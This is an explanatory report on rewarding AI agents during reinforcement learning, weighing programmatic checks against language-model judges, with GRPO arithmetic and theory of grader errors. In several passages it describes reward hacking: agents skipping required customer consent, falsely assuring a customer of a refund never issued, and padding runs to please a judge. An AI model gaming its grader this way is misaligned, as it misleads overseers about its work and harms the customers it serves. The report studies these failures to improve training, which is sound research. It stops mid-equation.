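# Verifiable environment rewards and language-model judge rewards for training agents

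## How agents are trained from rewards, and where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each attempt receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI developers use this method to train agents, which are language models that act over many steps through tools, a web browser, a terminal or a screen. An agent might fix a bug, book a flight or handle a customer's complaint.

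Training takes far more attempts than people could score by hand. NVIDIA reports about 1.2 million for its Nemotron 3 Super model. The scoring therefore has to be automated, either by a program that checks the result or by another AI model that reads the attempt and judges it. Developers and researchers disagree about how far to rely on each. Some would train only on tasks that a program can check, while others accept a model's judgement because much useful work produces nothing a program could test.

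### An order to cancel

In a simulated online shop, a customer who ordered a $60 desk lamp by mistake asks an agent to cancel the order and refund her card. The agent can call software tools to look up customers and orders, cancel an order and issue a refund. The shop's orders are stored in a small database, and a second language model plays the customer.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a shop of this kind, with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. The shop's written rules allow the agent to cancel an order only while its status is "pending". The agent must first confirm the customer's identity, get the order number and the reason for cancelling, list what it is about to do and get an explicit yes. Cancelling an order in this shop also triggers the refund. The desk-lamp example makes the refund a separate tool call, so that an agent can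 do one without the other.

### One training step

Researchers call the model in training the policy. A run (also called a trajectory or rollout) is one complete attempt, from the customer's first message to the end of the conversation. Language models pick their words partly at random, so several runs of the same task turn out differently, and training uses those differences. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model in a simulated shop, with eight runs per task. For the desk lamp task, a program gives a run 1 if the order's status reads "cancelled" and the card has received $60, and 0 otherwise. A group of eight runs might look like the one below.

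| Run | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked the customer to confirm, cancelled the order, refunded $60 to her card | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Cancelled the order and refunded $60 to her card without asking her to confirm | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | Asked her to confirm, cancelled the order, never issued the refund | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Cancelled the order, refunded $60 to a gift card | 0 | −0.58 |
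| 5 | Cancelled the order, refunded $6 to her card | 0 | −0.58 |
| 6 | Cancelled a different order of hers | 0 | −0.58 |
| 7 | Told her the money was on its way, called no tool | 0 | −0.58 |
| 8 | Repeated the same lookup until it ran out of steps | 0 | −0.58 |

The last column comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model alongside the policy, usually of similar size, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares each run with the average of its own group. The result is the run's advantage, which Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, write as

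A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std + ε)

Here r_i is the reward of run i, the mean and standard deviation cover all the runs in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Two passes in eight give a mean of 0.25. A passing run lies 0.75 above it and a failing run 0.25 below. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. So each passing run gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing run gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. (Software that divides by seven in the variance, as statisticians do for a sample, arrives at +1.62 and −0.54.)

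The rarer outcome in a group gets the larger advantage, whether positive or negative. A single pass among eight runs would get +2.65, and a single failure among eight would get −2.65. If all eight runs pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy's behaviour. For this reason, Wang and colleagues discard such groups, and NVIDIA recommends the method for tasks that a model can do sometimes but not reliably.

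Plain GRPO then assigns each run's advantage to every token, or word fragment, that the agent wrote in that run. It updates the policy by raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of those with a negative advantage. Two mechanisms keep the update small. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability at the time of the run beyond set limits, which Wang and colleagues put at 0.8 and 1.28. A penalty also discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The updated policy then produces new runs, and the cycle repeats.

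Every step in a run receives the same credit, including the correct ones. In run 3 the agent looked up the right customer, asked for her consent and cancelled the right order, but all of those steps receive −0.58 because the refund was missing. This matters more in longer tasks. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, describes runs of 50 to 200 steps with a single reward at the end. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) reports that researchers responded by rewarding individual tool calls or by having a model estimate the worth of each step.

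The formula uses r_i the same way whether it comes from a program's check or a language model's judgment, so equal rewards from either source change the policy equally.

### Two ways to score a run

A programmatic check is code that determines whether the agent succeeded, using the final state, the output or a test suite, without using a model. The score it produces is a verifiable reward. In the desk lamp example, the code queries the database after the conversation ends. It reads the order's status field and checks the payment history for a $60 refund to the customer's card.

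That check reads only two fields, so it would pass an agent that cancelled two other orders along with the lamp. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues use a stricter check. Their code compares the entire final database with a target that an annotator prepared, and it searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer asked for, such as a price. Each part gives 0 or 1 and the reward is their product, so a run has to pass both. This check takes more preparation because it only works if each task has exactly one correct outcome. To find ambiguous wording, the team ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and reviewed the tasks with zero or low success rates.

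The reward can instead come from a judge, which is a language model (or a vision-language model for screenshots) that reads a run or its result and scores it. In the simplest setup, the judge receives the customer's request, the shop's rules and the transcript, and answers whether the agent did the job. That answer becomes a judged reward of 1 or 0.

Developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of written criteria to mark one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the general scheme, in which a model assesses each criterion and a formula combines the marks into one number. A rubric for the lamp task could award one point for establishing the customer's identity, two for obtaining an explicit yes, three for cancelling the right order, three for refunding $60 to the card and one for telling the customer when to expect the money. Run 1 can earn all ten points, for a reward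 of 1.0. Run 2 can earn at most 0.8 because the agent didn't ask the customer to confirm. Run 3 gets 0.6 for the identity, the consent and the cancellation. GRPO uses these fractional rewards in the same way as rewards of 0 or 1.

The rubric separates run 1 from run 2, which the two-field query cannot do. But the query looks up whether the refund happened, while the judge has to infer it from what it reads, so the judge's score depends heavily on what the developer shows it. Run 7 is plainly a failure to a judge that sees the tool calls, but it looks like good service to one that sees only the messages.

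*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support agent whose tools can read records but cannot change them. The agent's only output is its answer, so checking the database afterwards cannot show how well it did. The developers trained it with GRPO on 4,270 past conversations. The reward favoured answers supported by the evidence and answers that covered the verified claims in the human operator's reply. A separate AI agent had checked those claims beforehand against the company's knowledge base and recorded tool results.

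Researchers use these terms loosely. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, notes that "rule-based" and "verifiable" rewards are often two names for the same thing. NVIDIA calls anything that scores a run a "verifier", including a judge, and Hu and colleagues count an evaluator's judgement among the possible sources of a verifiable reward. This report uses "verifiable" only for rewards that come from a programmatic check and "judged" for those that come from a language-model judge, because the dispute is about whether a model takes part in scoring.

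### How a score can be wrong

A false positive is a failed run that the grader scores as a success. Run 2 is a false positive because the agent cancelled without the explicit yes that the shop's rules require, and the database looks the same either way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own check, a reward of 1 may be necessary for success but not sufficient, for example when an agent processes a return the customer never confirmed. Under GRPO, the error gives run 2 an advantage of +1.73, the same as run 1, whereas correct grading would have given it −0.38.

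Developers can write more code to close such gaps. *VICT* (2026) traces rewards back to individual steps using checks that cover confirmations and forbidden updates as well as database edits and the final reply. Wang and colleagues subtract 0.5 from the reward if the agent changes any data before authenticating the customer. Each addition covers a lapse that someone anticipated. A judge given the shop's rules might catch a lapse nobody had listed, but it might also pass run 7.

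A false negative is the opposite error, a successful run that the grader scores as a failure. Suppose the customer had never said why she wanted to cancel. The rules allow two reasons, "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake". If the agent records one and the target database contains the other, an exact comparison fails an acceptable run. Some τ-bench tasks left out details like this. *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (2025) lists corrections to them, one of which adds the reasons the simulated customer should give for cancelling. Formatting differences can also cause false negatives when the code compares tool calls instead of final states. Modecrua and colleagues had to convert arguments to a common form first, because equivalent calls can store the same value as either text or a number.

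Yao and colleagues give some idea of how often the task itself is at fault. They examined the 40 failures among 115 GPT-4o runs in their shop and traced 4 to a typo or ambiguity in the customer's instructions and the other 36 to the agent. These figures cover one model on one set of tasks, and the team later fixed the four faulty tasks, but the faults occurred even though people had written the tasks with unusual care.

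Judges also produce false negatives. A judge might miss a refund call halfway through a long transcript, or mark an agent down for taking steps in an unexpected order.

Reward hacking means raising the score in ways the designers did not intend, without doing the task better. A single false positive is a grading mistake, but it becomes reward hacking when training makes that kind of run common. In the earlier example of the missing confirmation, an agent that never asks saves a turn and avoids the risk that the customer hesitates or changes her mind, so runs without the question may well pass more often than runs with it. GRPO would then reinforce the omission until the policy rarely asks. With a judge that sees only the messages, the shortcut is the one in run 7, a warm, confident sentence about a refund that does not exist. The policy needs no intention to cheat, because the algorithm reinforces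 whatever scored well.

Wang and colleagues expected this kind of trouble and added small deductions for repeated identical tool calls, malformed calls and overlong output. They may still have run into it. When they took a model that had already learned from demonstrations and trained it further with reinforcement learning on general shop tasks, its success rate dropped from 74.3% to 68.1%. They suggest that the model may have fallen into tool-call loops or exploited flaws in the reward, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

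### How the choice arose

Reinforcement learning for language models began with human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the policy trains against that model's scores. Hu and colleagues place GPT-4 and Claude in this line of work. Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked more reliably, because code can compare an answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever they could validate an answer and a reward model for everything else, including creative writing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then dropped learned reward models for reasoning tasks, citing reward hacking. Researchers applied the same kind of reward to agents, scoring the final answer or the success of the task. This works well for a shop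 with a database and for many on-screen tasks, where code can read a changed web address or a completed transaction as evidence of success. It works poorly for some other agent tasks, such as writing reports from web searches. In *Deep Research*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) survey agents that search the web and write up what they find. Evaluators can match a short answer against the correct one, but they assess a full report on factual accuracy, citations, structure and coverage of the key points, which can't be checked against a stored answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards are only as useful as the ground truth available to check against. For tasks without ground truth, researchers turned to rubrics, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes this change as replacing the pass-fail verifier with a language-model judge.

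## The arguments for checkable tasks and for judged rewards

Few people argue for using only checkable tasks or only judged rewards. DeepSeek dropped learned reward models for reasoning tasks but kept them for general questions, and supporters of judged rewards accept that exact checks work well in mathematics and coding. The disagreement is about the many tasks in between.

### The case for checkable tasks only

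1. A programmatic check is cheap to run, gives the same answer every time and does not depend on what the agent says about its own work.
2. A learned grader, meaning any neural network that assigns scores, becomes less reliable as a policy trains against it.
3. Skills that an agent learns on checkable tasks carry over to work that no program can check.
4. So developers should train on checkable tasks and rely on carry-over for the rest.

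An agent can fool even a check that always gives the same answer. The two-field check on the desk lamp order passes run 2, where the agent skipped the customer's consent, and it would make the same mistake every time it scored that run.

The claim that a program is harder to persuade than a judge is more modest and more plausible. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), an agent has 20 turns to write a program that meets a fixed specification. The environment keeps its own record of what the verification software returned and computes the score from that record, not from the agent's reasoning text, so the agent gains nothing by claiming that its program passes. Run 7 in the lamp shop likewise fails the database check despite the agent's false assurance about the refund.

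A judge has no such protection. *Lean4AgenticRL* gives an example in which the reward depends partly on a judge and favours repeated attempts to fix and retest code. An agent can run the same test command several times without fixing anything, and the judge may wrongly score this as persistence.

Checking answers automatically can take far fewer resources than judging them. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with formal proof software. Judges can require a lot of compute at any scale. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, observe that the most accurate judges write long critiques, often several per answer, which take up a large share of the compute in each training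 step.

But checks can also be slow. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the DeepSeek-R1 report, that they did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software-engineering tasks because evaluation took so long.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a post of July 2025, turned the appeal of checking into a general rule. Many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in and a moment to check. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

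- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- solutions can be ranked from better to worse, and not only passed or failed.

With these in place, a model can take many training steps and learn a lot from each. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that a new diet is easy to propose but takes years to test.

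Wei's list doesn't require the verifier to be a program. One of his examples is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly check that it works. A fast, accurate judge would also satisfy the list, and a rubric score meets the last property better than a pass-fail test does. So verifier's law supports training on whatever is easy to verify, whether a program or a judge does the verifying. It is a reason to prefer programs only if judges turn out to be slow or noisy.

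### Why learned graders might fail under training

DeepSeek's experience is the main support for the claim that learned graders degrade. Guo and colleagues kept neural reward models out of reasoning tasks because they had seen policies learn to exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Their other reasons were that retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of computing power and that the extra model complicates training.

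The first reason applies even though the grader itself doesn't change during training, because the runs it has to score do change. A neural network may score ordinary runs sensibly but give high marks to odd runs that the policy seldom produces at first. GRPO then makes those runs more common, so the policy drifts towards behavior that the grader scores wrongly.

Guo and colleagues did use a learned grader for general questions. They trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, with another DeepSeek model choosing the better answer in each pair. The labelling model compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths overall, to keep the reward model from simply favouring long answers. Even with these precautions, they found that longer training on this reward could lead to hacking, and they used it only in the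 last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

This is good evidence about one kind of grader, a reward model that produced a single number for a single answer. DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools at the time. A judge that reads an agent's tool calls or opens the changed file has more information. DeepSeek's three reasons do not settle whether that is enough for the judge to withstand a long training run, which needs to be tested separately. DeepSeek has since adopted a rubric-guided judge for its V4 model, according to Agnihotri and Kapoor.

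Silver and Sutton have a different objection, which would apply even to a judge that nobody could fool. They object to "prejudgement", in which an expert judges an agent's action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues, so the expert's understanding limits how good the agent can become. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from consequences in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a tutor, or measured carbon dioxide for a climate project.

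Silver and Sutton were writing about human raters, but their objection to scoring an action by how it looks also applies to a language model that learned its standards from human writing and sees only a transcript. The objection doesn't rule out using a model to help measure how the action turned out. They count a person's report that a cake tasted good as a grounded reward, even though no program could check it. They also suggest that a neural network could choose and combine the signals that fit a user's goal, with the user's feedback correcting the network over time.

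### The weak link is carry-over

Even if checks take few resources to run and learned graders are unreliable, it doesn't follow that developers should train only on checkable tasks. That conclusion also requires that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, and the sources cited for the other claims do little to support this. Without carry-over, an agent could be excellent at cancelling orders but poor at writing reports, which would make it of little use to someone who needs a report.

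Silver and Sutton mention the argument that even one reward signal, pursued effectively in a rich enough environment, may produce broad ability, because reaching a simple goal in a complicated world takes many skills. But they add that a single signal does not seem to meet the needs of a general-purpose assistant.

Wei predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. Strong carry-over from verifiable tasks to others would narrow that gap. Guo and colleagues similarly expect machines to surpass people in domains that a verifier can evaluate, but call the rest an open challenge, citing writing as an example. Their reasoning-focused training did little to raise scores on benchmarks of user preference.

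Those who doubt that gains on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks can try to make more tasks checkable. Wei recommends researching a task in advance to make its answers easier to check. A competition problem becomes trivial to check once someone has written the answer key, and a coding problem becomes quick to check with enough test cases. This moves the work from running the check to preparing it, and that preparation is what supporters of judged rewards complain about.

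### The case for judged rewards

1. Much useful work has no outcome that a program can test.
2. Where a program can test the outcome, the test is often wrong, and it is expensive to write and maintain.
3. A judge can score both sorts of task accurately enough to train on.
4. So developers should accept judged rewards, because the extra tasks are worth more than the judge's errors cost.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues draw on medicine and science to argue that verifiable rewards work where an answer is clearly right or wrong, but that real-world reasoning requires weighing several criteria at once. A good answer to a patient's question, for example, might have to be accurate, mention the warning signs and avoid false reassurance. A rubric written for that question can list all these requirements, which no stored answer can capture.

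Kar, Bachmann and colleagues at Apple (2026) make the same case for web-browsing agents in *Weblica*. They train agents on thousands of recorded and machine-generated websites. Many web tasks are too open-ended for a program or text matching to evaluate, so GPT-4o reads the task, the agent's actions and the screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. Its judgments agreed with those of human evaluators 88% of the time.

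Some of Kar and colleagues' tasks are not open-ended. In one, the agent has to change a rider's number from 42 to 77 on a profile page, rename the team and save. A few lines of code reading the saved values could probably check that. But they had tens of thousands of generated tasks across more than 2,500 sites, and using one judge for all of them saved the labour of writing separate checks. That is a good reason to use a judge, but it is separate from the argument about open-ended work. If coding agents become able to write reliable checks along with the websites, the labour argument will become weaker, but the argument about open-ended work will still apply.

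*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes three criticisms of rule-based checks on the computer tasks where developers already use them.

**Rules miss valid answers** because many results can satisfy one instruction, and a rule cannot list them all. An instruction to draw a picture is an extreme case, and the mismatched cancellation reason in the lamp shop is a milder one. Wan and colleagues had people re-check the runs on which rules and a model judge disagreed, without showing them either verdict. They agreed with the judge more often than with the rules.

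**Each application needs its own parser**, which is code that extracts the relevant facts from the application's layout or internal data. The alternative is to build a mock version of the application. An update to the application can break the parser.

**Rules go out of date.** If a task asks for the name of a company's chief executive, the stored answer becomes wrong when the company appoints someone else, and the rule then fails every agent that gives the correct name.

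The complaint about missed answers is the most serious, because better engineering only partly fixes it. A developer can keep to tasks with exactly one correct outcome, as Yao and colleagues did in τ-bench, but must then leave out the rest. The complaint about stale answers is easier to address, because a recorded or generated website doesn't change unless someone changes it. *Weblica*'s own environments avoid the problem this way, though they differ somewhat from the live web. Developers need parsers for other people's software, but much less for an environment they built and whose database they can read.

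The claim about accuracy is the most open to doubt. Wan and colleagues concede that limited accuracy has kept earlier judges from replacing rules. They attribute part of the problem to judges doing worse as they are given more screenshots from a run, even when the decisive one is always included. To address this, they have a single model judge in separate roles, first choosing which screenshot to examine and then reading that one closely on its own. They report that agents trained on its scores did at least as well on unseen tasks, on average, as agents trained on rules. Agnihotri and Kapoor write that judges are also overconfident, sensitive to the order of the options and sometimes fooled by a single token.

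### Letting the task decide

Many researchers favor combining the two. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, holds that programmatic checks are strongest where the result is structured, as with database fields, test results and transaction receipts. A goal such as "make this document accurate" can't be reduced to one condition, so the survey recommends layers for such goals: code for whatever must always hold, tests specific to the field, independent models where they help, and a person accountable for the remaining doubtful cases.

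*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of coding agents based on Alibaba's Qwen models, divides the work in a similar way. Test suites score tasks like software repair, where they are reliable and easy to scale. Rubrics, and judges that operate the finished program, score how it looks and behaves, since tests alone miss part of what the user wanted. The study also warns that either kind of grader may guide a weak policy well but fail once the policy becomes too capable for it, so developers have to keep improving the grader during training.

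Dividing tasks this way is sensible, but it doesn't settle the hardest cases. People can agree to test a sorting function with code and to score an essay some other way. They disagree about tasks where a check exists but is incomplete, such as most customer service and much computer use, and about whether to train on tasks with no check. Evidence on five points would help settle the dispute.

| Evidence | What the case for checkable tasks predicts | What the case for judged rewards predicts |
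|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Checks agree with careful human reviewers more often than judges do | On the same runs, judges agree with reviewers at least as often, above all where several outcomes are acceptable |
| Training results | Where both rewards are available, agents trained on checks do better on new tasks | Agents trained on judged scores match or beat them |
| Exploitation | Judged scores keep rising after real success has stalled, while checked scores stay honest | Agents exploit gaps in checks as well, and a good judge holds up through a full training run |
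| Carry-over | Training on checkable tasks also improves reports, advice and other open-ended work | The improvement is small, and training on judged open-ended tasks adds much more |
| Cost | Checks cost less in total, with writing and upkeep included | One judge costs less than writing and maintaining checks for many applications |

If the right choice of reward depends on the task, checks will train better agents on tasks where code can read the whole outcome, and judges will do so on the rest. Comparing the trained agents requires care because experimenters have to define success on the new tasks. If they reuse the rules that trained one of the agents, valid results that the rules miss will count against both agents, and an agent that has learned to exploit the rules will look better than it is.

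## Theory: what errors in the reward do to learning

Checks and judges both make mistakes, but training can still succeed. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which GRPO improves a policy despite grading errors, whether the grader is a check or a judge.

### The condition for learning

For a pass/fail grader, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful runs it passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed runs it passes. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average reward is TPR for successful runs and FPR for failed runs.

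In a very large group, the mean and standard deviation in GRPO's advantage formula settle at fixed values, m and σ. So

average advantage of a successful run = (TPR − m) / σ

average advantage of a failed run = (FPR − m) / σ

Subtracting the second line from the first removes m and leaves the gap between them:

gap = (TPR − FPR) / σ

Statisticians call TPR − FPR Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes successful and failed runs equally often. If J is positive, successful runs get higher advantages than failed ones and the policy improves. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, training makes failure more common.

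Rad and colleagues also work out the speed. If p is the share of runs that fail and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest case, with one way to succeed and one way to fail,

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone sets the direction. The last factor makes learning slow on tasks that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always passes. Learning stops at p = 1 because there are no successes to reinforce.

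According to the equation, the policy reaches the same end point whenever J is above zero, and errors affect only how long that takes. The team estimates that training with a grader at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

A programmatic check can have a negative J on a single task. For example, when the stored answer names a company's former chief executive, TPR is 0 and FPR is above 0, so training teaches the agent the outdated name. The derivation treats each task separately, so a good average J across a set of tasks can hide tasks like this.

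### Testing the condition with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They treated the test suite's results as correct and randomly flipped them at chosen rates before passing them to GRPO. Each setting ran for 1,410 steps, with five repeats. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | FPR | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
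|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. The claim that the settings reach a common end point is less certain, because the runs stopped while the noisy settings were still behind. The team leaves open where those settings would have ended.

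The team also switched off the penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference copy. In their equations, a policy trained with the penalty instead settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty. A lower J weakens the pull of the reward, so the policy stops improving sooner. With such a penalty, random errors can therefore lower the final success rate as well as slow learning.

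Other experiments show that training can tolerate many reward errors but sometimes fails for unexplained reasons. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. In one, by Lv, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the questions had the wrong sign, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. J indicates which way random errors should push an average policy, but it evidently leaves out something about the model.

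### Why false positives cost more on hard tasks

Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of its runs, and a lenient judge passes 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Out of 1,000 runs, the judge passes 16 of the 20 successes and 98 of the 980 failures. It passes 11.4% of all runs, and 86% of the runs it passes are failures.

For rewards of 0 and 1, σ is the square root of a(1 − a), where a is the share of runs accepted. Here σ is √(0.114 × 0.886) = 0.318, so the gap is 0.7 / 0.318 = 2.2. The table compares this judge with a perfect grader and with a strict check that rejects 44% of successes but never accepts a failure. The rates are invented for the example.

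| Grader | TPR | FPR | J | Runs accepted | Failures among them | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2% | 0% | 7.1 |
| Lenient judge | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 11.4% | 86% | 2.2 |
| Strict check | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.1% | 0% | 5.3 |

The strict check has the lower J but more than twice the gap. Failures outnumber successes 49 to 1, so even a small FPR lets many failures pass. These extra passes raise σ and shrink the advantage of a real success. False negatives make passes rarer, which lowers σ.

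The order reverses on easy tasks, where wrongly rejecting successes leaves the smaller gap. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the gap is 1.5 when the grader wrongly rejects 30% of successes and 2.7 when it wrongly accepts 30% of failures.

This fits the two rows with J = 0.3 in the experiment, where the grader with only false negatives did better. The model was failing most problems, so false positives should have hurt more. The effect of σ on mostly failed problems explains the difference better than the result Rad and colleagues connect it to. Their result is about the last stage of training, when few failures remain. At that stage the theory favours the grader with no false negatives, so it can't explain why that grader did worse.

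The figures above are for very large groups. With eight runs per task, the gap between a pass and a fail cannot exceed about 3. The same calculation for groups of eight gives average gaps of 2.6 for the perfect grader, 1.6 for the lenient judge and 1.5 for the strict check. The strict check loses its lead because it accepts nothing in 91% of groups, compared with 38% for the lenient judge, and a group without a pass has no effect on the policy.

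The strict check regains its lead if the developer discards groups with identical scores and generates more, as Wang and colleagues did in the simulated shop. Each remaining group then moves the policy, on average, about six times as far in the right direction as a group scored by the lenient judge, but the developer has to generate about seven times as many groups to find them. On a hard task, a strict grader therefore needs more computing power, while a lenient one causes the updates to reward many failed attempts.

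### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a grader errs can mathematically correct for the average effect of those errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. In the paper's notation, ρ₀ is the false-positive rate and ρ₁ is the false-negative rate, which equals 1 − TPR. The lenient judge has ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2.

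The backward correction replaces the reward r with

(r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

For the lenient judge, a pass becomes 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. A successful run passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A failed run's average reward is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. These averages match the rewards that a perfect grader would give. Because the correction divides by J, a poor grader with J = 0.2 has every reward multiplied by five, including any random error in it.

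The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₁. It gives each run the judge accepts a weight of ρ₁ and each run it rejects a weight of ρ₁ − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 for the lenient judge. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for successful runs and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for failed runs. The update therefore makes failed runs less likely, and the share of successful runs rises because the probabilities must add up to 1.

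Neither correction has any effect in plain GRPO. Both only stretch or shift the original reward, and GRPO undoes this when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. With two passes in a group of eight, corrected rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 give the same advantages, +1.73 and −0.58, as rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrected values directly, without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

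They trained small models on mathematics problems and flipped rewards at random with ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, the lenient judge's rates. Both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training on clean rewards. In a harder test, the false-positive rate was 0.2 and the false-negative rate was 0.05 or 0.45, depending on how the model formatted its answer. Training on the uncorrected rewards lowered the average score on six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward correction instead raised it to 31.2%, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

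The uncorrected result is evidence against the idea that errors only slow learning, because the model got worse even though J was at least 0.35 for every format. Uncorrected noise also damaged skills outside mathematics. A Llama model's accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, while models trained with either correction stayed at about 74%.

It's less clear why the corrections helped. The uncorrected reward already favours successful runs on average, by the argument about J. The team acknowledge that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, and that the constant in their forward correction matters only through practical details such as finite groups and clipping. They also stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation in their corrected runs, which may account for part of the gain.

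Outside such tests, a developer has to estimate the error rates. Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule rejects. If the rule accepts 100 answers and the model finds 2 correct ones in a tenth of the rejected answers, the rule has probably rejected about 20 correct answers in all, so its false-negative rate is 20 / 120, or 17%. They assume that everything the rule accepts is correct, which is reasonable for strict checks but not for lenient judges. With a real rule instead of artificial noise, correcting for the estimated errors added between 1.4 and 2.4 points over the uncorrected rule across four models. When the small model replaced the rule, all four did worse than with the rule alone.

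Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, in an experiment by Zhu where the stored answers were wrong in the same way as the model's own mistakes. They also found no test of either correction against the more dangerous kind of false positive, which a policy can learn to produce.

### Errors that a policy can learn to produce

Everything so far assumes that errors are random. A real grader tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of run, as the desk lamp check does when the agent acts without the customer's consent.

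Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic if it depends on some feature of the response, such as its format or a keyword. They call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

An exploitable error changes J during training, even though the grader stays the same. In the group of eight lamp runs, one is a real success, one skips the consent but passes the check, and six fail the check. The check passes one of the seven failures, so FPR is 0.14 and J is a high 0.86. Training makes the two kinds of run that pass more common and the runs that fail the check rarer. Suppose it ends with half the runs asking for consent and half skipping it. Every failure now passes, so FPR is 1 and J is 0.

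The policy has still improved in this example, from 12.5% real success to 50%, but it might not stay there. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, when several kinds of run earn the same reward, the kind that was most common at the start gradually replaces the others. They derive this for different correct solutions, but the derivation depends only on the reward, so it also applies to a shortcut that earns the same reward as a correct solution. An agent that skips the question slightly more often than it asks it would drift towards always skipping it, while still earning a perfect score.

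Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this directly. They assume a fixed grader that never rejects a correct response, and they sort responses into correct ones (C), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). If h is the share of accepted responses that are errors, then h grows whenever

(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_N) + h × ‖s_H − s_C‖² > 0

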